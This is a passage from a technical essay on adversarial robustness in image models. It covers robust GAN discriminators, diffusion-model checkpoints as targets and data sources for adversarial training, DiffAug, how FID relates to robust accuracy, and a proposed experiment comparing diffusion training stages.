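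$$1 \approx D(G(z; w_{t+1})) - D(G(z; w_t)) \le L_D\,L_G\,\lVert w_{t+1}-w_t\rVert$$

The generator must therefore move its weights by at least about $1/(L_D L_G)$. A fragile discriminator has a large $L_D$, so a tiny change is enough to fool it, much as an imperceptible perturbation fools a classifier. Liu and Hsieh conclude that the generator then takes tiny steps and trains slowly.

The inequality alone doesn't establish that. It gives the smallest change that could fool the discriminator, not the change that training makes, and it doesn't show whether the change improves the images. The argument still needs a reason why fooling a fragile discriminator teaches the generator so little.

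*Adversarial symmetric GANs* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2019) notes that the generator learns by following the discriminator's gradient with respect to the image, the same gradient an attacker uses to craft adversarial examples. If the discriminator is easy to fool with meaningless noise, its gradient mostly describes such noise. The paper points out that ordinary GAN training partly remedies this, because each generator update produces fake images adapted to fool the current discriminator, which then trains on them, but the real images are never adapted in this way.

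In AS-GAN, a one-step attack changes the real images by 1/255 after each ordinary discriminator update, and the discriminator trains on them again. The attack reduced the share of real images that the discriminator recognised as real from 98% to 50% without this extra training, but only from 99% to 93% with it. With the extra training, the discriminator's gradients also began to show recognisable features, such as the outline of a face.

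Liu, Xu and colleagues measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images in the features of a standard network; a lower FID is better. For one small architecture, AS-GAN lowered it from 28.05 to 25.50 on CIFAR-10 and from 20.45 to 10.90 on photographs of faces. Two controls support the explanation. Updating the discriminator twice on the same unaltered images did about as well as the baseline, and replacing the attack with random noise did slightly worse. So the benefit depends on the direction of the change, just as the damage from an adversarial example does.

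They report about 25% extra training time, but their own timings show a 33% increase, from 19.83 seconds per epoch without the attack to 26.40 with it. Larger perturbations eventually made the images worse than the baseline's. They advise starting without any perturbation while the discriminator is still weak. Ngnawé and colleagues later recommended much the same schedule for classifiers.

These experiments are decent evidence that a robust discriminator helps a GAN to train. Liu and Hsieh report a speed-up of three to seven times, measured by the inception score, which rewards generated images that a standard classifier labels confidently and that cover many classes. But the speed-up is in the generator's convergence. Neither paper measures how quickly a classifier reaches a given robust accuracy, and AS-GAN has no classifier to defend because it doesn't use class labels.

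Adversarial training can also improve diffusion models. *Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (2025) fine-tunes released diffusion models adversarially and reports an FID of 17.36 instead of 27.72 for ImageNet pictures generated in only five denoising steps. This training prepares the network for its own errors during generation. It is an open question whether it also makes the network's features better for defending a classifier. This would be fairly easy to test, since the original and fine-tuned checkpoints have the same architecture and can be compared directly.

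### Fine-tuning a diffusion encoder

Huang and colleagues adversarially trained a diffusion encoder, the diffusion counterpart of Rob-GAN. It was slower to train than a WRN-34-10 with DRA and less accurate on both clean and attacked images. Compared with a WRN-34-10 without DRA, its clean accuracy was three points higher but its robust accuracy was only half a point higher, so the diffusion weights seem to have helped mostly with classifying clean images.

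Huang and colleagues mention another drawback. Many diffusion models receive the class label during training, which improves their features, but a classifier can't receive the label of the image it is supposed to classify. The diffusion model can therefore be given the label when it serves as a training target, but not when it serves as the classifier.

This early exploration used one finished checkpoint and may not have been tuned as carefully as DRA. An earlier checkpoint might help most with fine-tuning, which can change weights that stay fixed in a frozen feature extractor. A half-trained encoder could therefore be nearly as good a starting point as a finished one, and the defender could skip the rest of the diffusion training.

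### Do better generators make better training data?

An early checkpoint usually generates worse images than a late one, so the choice of checkpoint may matter if a defence depends on image quality. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of image quality by replacing images from DDPM with images from EDM, a newer diffusion model, and leaving the rest of an existing recipe almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the FID is 3.17 for DDPM and 1.97 for EDM. People can't see the difference between the two sets of images, but the classifiers trained on them differed considerably.

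The rows below compare the EDM results with earlier ones from a DDPM-style model. Both used a WRN-28-10 network and one million generated images. The batch size and number of epochs also match, except on TinyImageNet, where the EDM run used half of each. The attack is AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, older images | Clean, EDM images | Robust, older images | Robust, EDM images |
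|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.33% | 91.43% | 60.73% | 63.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.08% | 68.06% | 31.40% | 35.65% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 94.39% | 95.19% | 61.09% | 61.85% |
| TinyImageNet | 60.95% | 65.19% | 26.66% | 31.30% |

EDM differs from the older DDPM in how its images get class labels, as well as in image quality. On CIFAR, DDPM generated images without labels and another network had to label them, while EDM received the class as an input. In 400-epoch runs on CIFAR-10, EDM images gave 1.84 points more robust accuracy than DDPM images had in earlier work, but about half of that lead disappeared when Wang and colleagues used an EDM without class labels.

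The TinyImageNet row doesn't have this problem, because both generators received class labels and had been trained on the full ImageNet. The gain is 4.64 points even though training with the EDM images was shorter, which is good evidence that the newer model's images are better for adversarial training. The generator's training data may matter even more. With an EDM trained only on TinyImageNet, robust accuracy was 23.40%, compared with 21.56% without generated images.

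Wang and colleagues also found that EDM's own sampling procedure beat an older one, DDIM, on FID, clean accuracy and robust accuracy. However, Huang and colleagues suggest that image quality may not be the essential reason why generated images help, and cite earlier work which found such images easier to classify than real photographs. If image quality were the only reason, we could predict a checkpoint's value from the FID of its images and would nearly always choose a late one.

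In purification, there is little connection between image quality and robustness. *Purify++* (2023) ran one EDM checkpoint with two numerical solvers, whose generated images had very different FIDs, especially when they took few steps. At each solver's best noise level, robust accuracy under 40-step PGD was about the same. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured the FID between purified adversarial images and clean ones across several purification methods and noise levels. Purification brought the two sets closer together, but a lower FID did not consistently go with higher robust accuracy.

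These findings don't really conflict. A purifier has to remove the attacker's change from a particular image, and a collection of images can have excellent overall statistics while each image still carries some of that change. A data source only has to produce varied, correctly labelled images, which is closer to what FID measures. So a checkpoint that is good for one purpose could easily be mediocre for the other.

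### Training on unfinished images

Low-quality images can still be useful for training a classifier. *DiffAug* (Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, 2024) adds a random amount of noise to a training photograph, applies a diffusion model once, and trains the classifier to give the result the photograph's original label. The result is nearly identical to the photograph when the noise is light, but heavy noise leaves it so blurred that some dogs look more like buildings.

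DiffAug training barely reduced accuracy on clean ImageNet images, even though it included wrongly labelled images, such as buildings labelled "dog". Accuracy went from 76.15% to 75.95% for a ResNet-50 and from 83.71% to 83.59% for a vision transformer. On images with severe artificial corruption, such as blur or bad weather, accuracy rose from 17.87% to 20.87% for the ResNet and from 50.75% to 52.78% for the transformer. When the ResNet averaged its predictions over nine denoised copies of each test image, DiffAug training raised its accuracy on the corrupted images from 27.12% to 32.22%.

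Sastry and colleagues use a single denoising step, even though multi-step denoising gives better images. They explain that after one step, the images most likely to have the wrong label also look the worst, so the classifier can learn to be less confident when an image looks bad. They confirmed that its confidence fell as the noise increased. For example, more steps would turn a blurred image labelled "dog" into a sharp picture of a building with the same label, and the classifier would have no visible sign that the label was wrong.

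None of these results show how well the classifier resists white-box attacks. Random corruptions are not chosen to fool the classifier, and the only adversarial test measures certified accuracy with a diffusion denoiser in front of the network. Sastry and colleagues leave combining DiffAug with adversarial training to future work. DiffAug also produces its unfinished images with the diffusion model's final weights, not an earlier checkpoint.

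Still, their explanation suggests how images from an early checkpoint might affect a classifier. These images would often be malformed, and a class-conditional model that has barely learned its classes would also mislabel many of them. If the malformed images were the mislabelled ones, they might harm the classifier less than their FID suggests. A checkpoint that generates convincing objects of the wrong class would be more dangerous.

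DiffAug's theory also includes a useful warning about gradients. For an ideal denoiser, the derivative of the denoised image $\hat{x}$ with respect to the noisy image $x_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}\left[m \mid x_t\right]$$

where $m$ is the unknown clean image (up to scaling) and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. An attacker who differentiates through the denoiser multiplies the classifier's gradient by this covariance matrix, which stretches it along the directions in which plausible clean images differ. The result looks like parts of objects. Many researchers treat such image-like gradients as a sign of robustness, but here the denoiser can produce them whatever classifier stands behind it.

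### How features change during diffusion training

Several studies compare checkpoints of one diffusion model, but they evaluate the features or images without adversarial attacks. In *From Image to Video*, Vélez, Polanía and colleagues (2025) trained small readout networks on frozen features from a large video-generating transformer. After 20% of training, the features already gave over 90% of final performance on several tasks, but performance on recognition tasks kept improving. Classification is a recognition task, so using an early checkpoint would probably lower clean accuracy somewhat.

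With little training data, more training can make the features worse. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained diffusion models on 4,096 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. At first the best linear-probe accuracy rose, and a moderate noise level gave the best features. Later the models began to memorise their training images, and the features got steadily worse as the noise level increased. The best noise level therefore depends on the checkpoint, so comparing checkpoints at a single noise level may put some at an unfair disadvantage.

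*Evaluating the Representation Space of Diffusion Models via Self-Supervised Principles* (2026) finds the same pattern with a measure that needs no labels. It estimates how much of the feature space is taken up by variation from noise and routine image alterations. This share fell throughout training when data was plentiful. With little data, it fell and then rose again before memorisation set in, so the rise could signal when to stop training. The noise was random rather than adversarial, so lower sensitivity to it does not establish robustness to attacks.

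A linear probe is a safer guide than FID for choosing a checkpoint, and it takes little computation. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, choosing the checkpoint with the best images, as measured by FID, would have worked fairly well, since better FID went with better probe accuracy. It would have failed in *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), which trains a diffusion model on pictures of marine plankton. FID kept improving throughout training, but from about epoch 100 the loss on held-out images rose slowly and the linear probe stopped improving. Pictures within a plankton class look much alike, so a model that overfits its training pictures still produces ones that resemble the held-out set.

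The best argument for trying an early checkpoint comes from *There and Back Again* (2024), which generates images from the same starting noise at successive points in training. On CIFAR-10, the low-frequency content appeared early in training and then stayed fairly stable, while further training refined the high-frequency detail. If the features develop in the same order, an early checkpoint would respond mainly to broad shapes and colours and be less sensitive to the fine detail that seems to make masked autoencoders fragile.

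That assumption is doubtful, because a network may react strongly to texture that it can't yet reproduce in its outputs. Early features are also worse at recognition, and an attacker can use low frequencies too. I can only guess, but I expect any advantage to be small for DRA in particular, because even Stable Diffusion, with different training data and a different architecture, provided much of the benefit.

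### What a direct test would involve

A simple experiment could test whether the training stage matters. A researcher would train one class-conditional diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and save its weights at, say, 2%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of training, along with the untrained network as a control. The architecture and data would stay the same. For each checkpoint, the researcher would choose the noise level with a linear probe, then use the checkpoint as the DRA target when training a WRN-28-10 with one million generated images from a fixed source. They would train every classifier with the same number of epochs and attack steps, and test them all with AutoAttack at 8/255.

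Three runs for each of the six targets would take just under 1,000 GPU-hours at the speed Huang and colleagues report, not counting the diffusion training. A difference of 0.2 points between two checkpoints would be about twice its standard error if the runs varied as much as Wang and colleagues' five baseline runs did. DRA's whole gain in this setting is 0.74 points, so the test could detect a checkpoint that loses a third of that gain, but not one that loses much less.

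The same checkpoints could also provide starting weights for adversarial fine-tuning or generate the images for DM-AT. For DM-AT, the researcher should filter either every checkpoint's images or none. Wang and colleagues kept only the best-scoring one million of five million images, and such a filter would hide many of an early checkpoint's failures. Tests of frozen features with fresh noise would need EOT.

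The DRA runs would be worth repeating with a diffusion model trained on only about 4,000 images, because the quality of that model's features peaks well before training ends. If robust accuracy peaked at the same checkpoint as linear probe accuracy, a defender could use the probe to choose a checkpoint without running attacks. If it peaked earlier, the early features would have some robustness that clean accuracy doesn't reflect.
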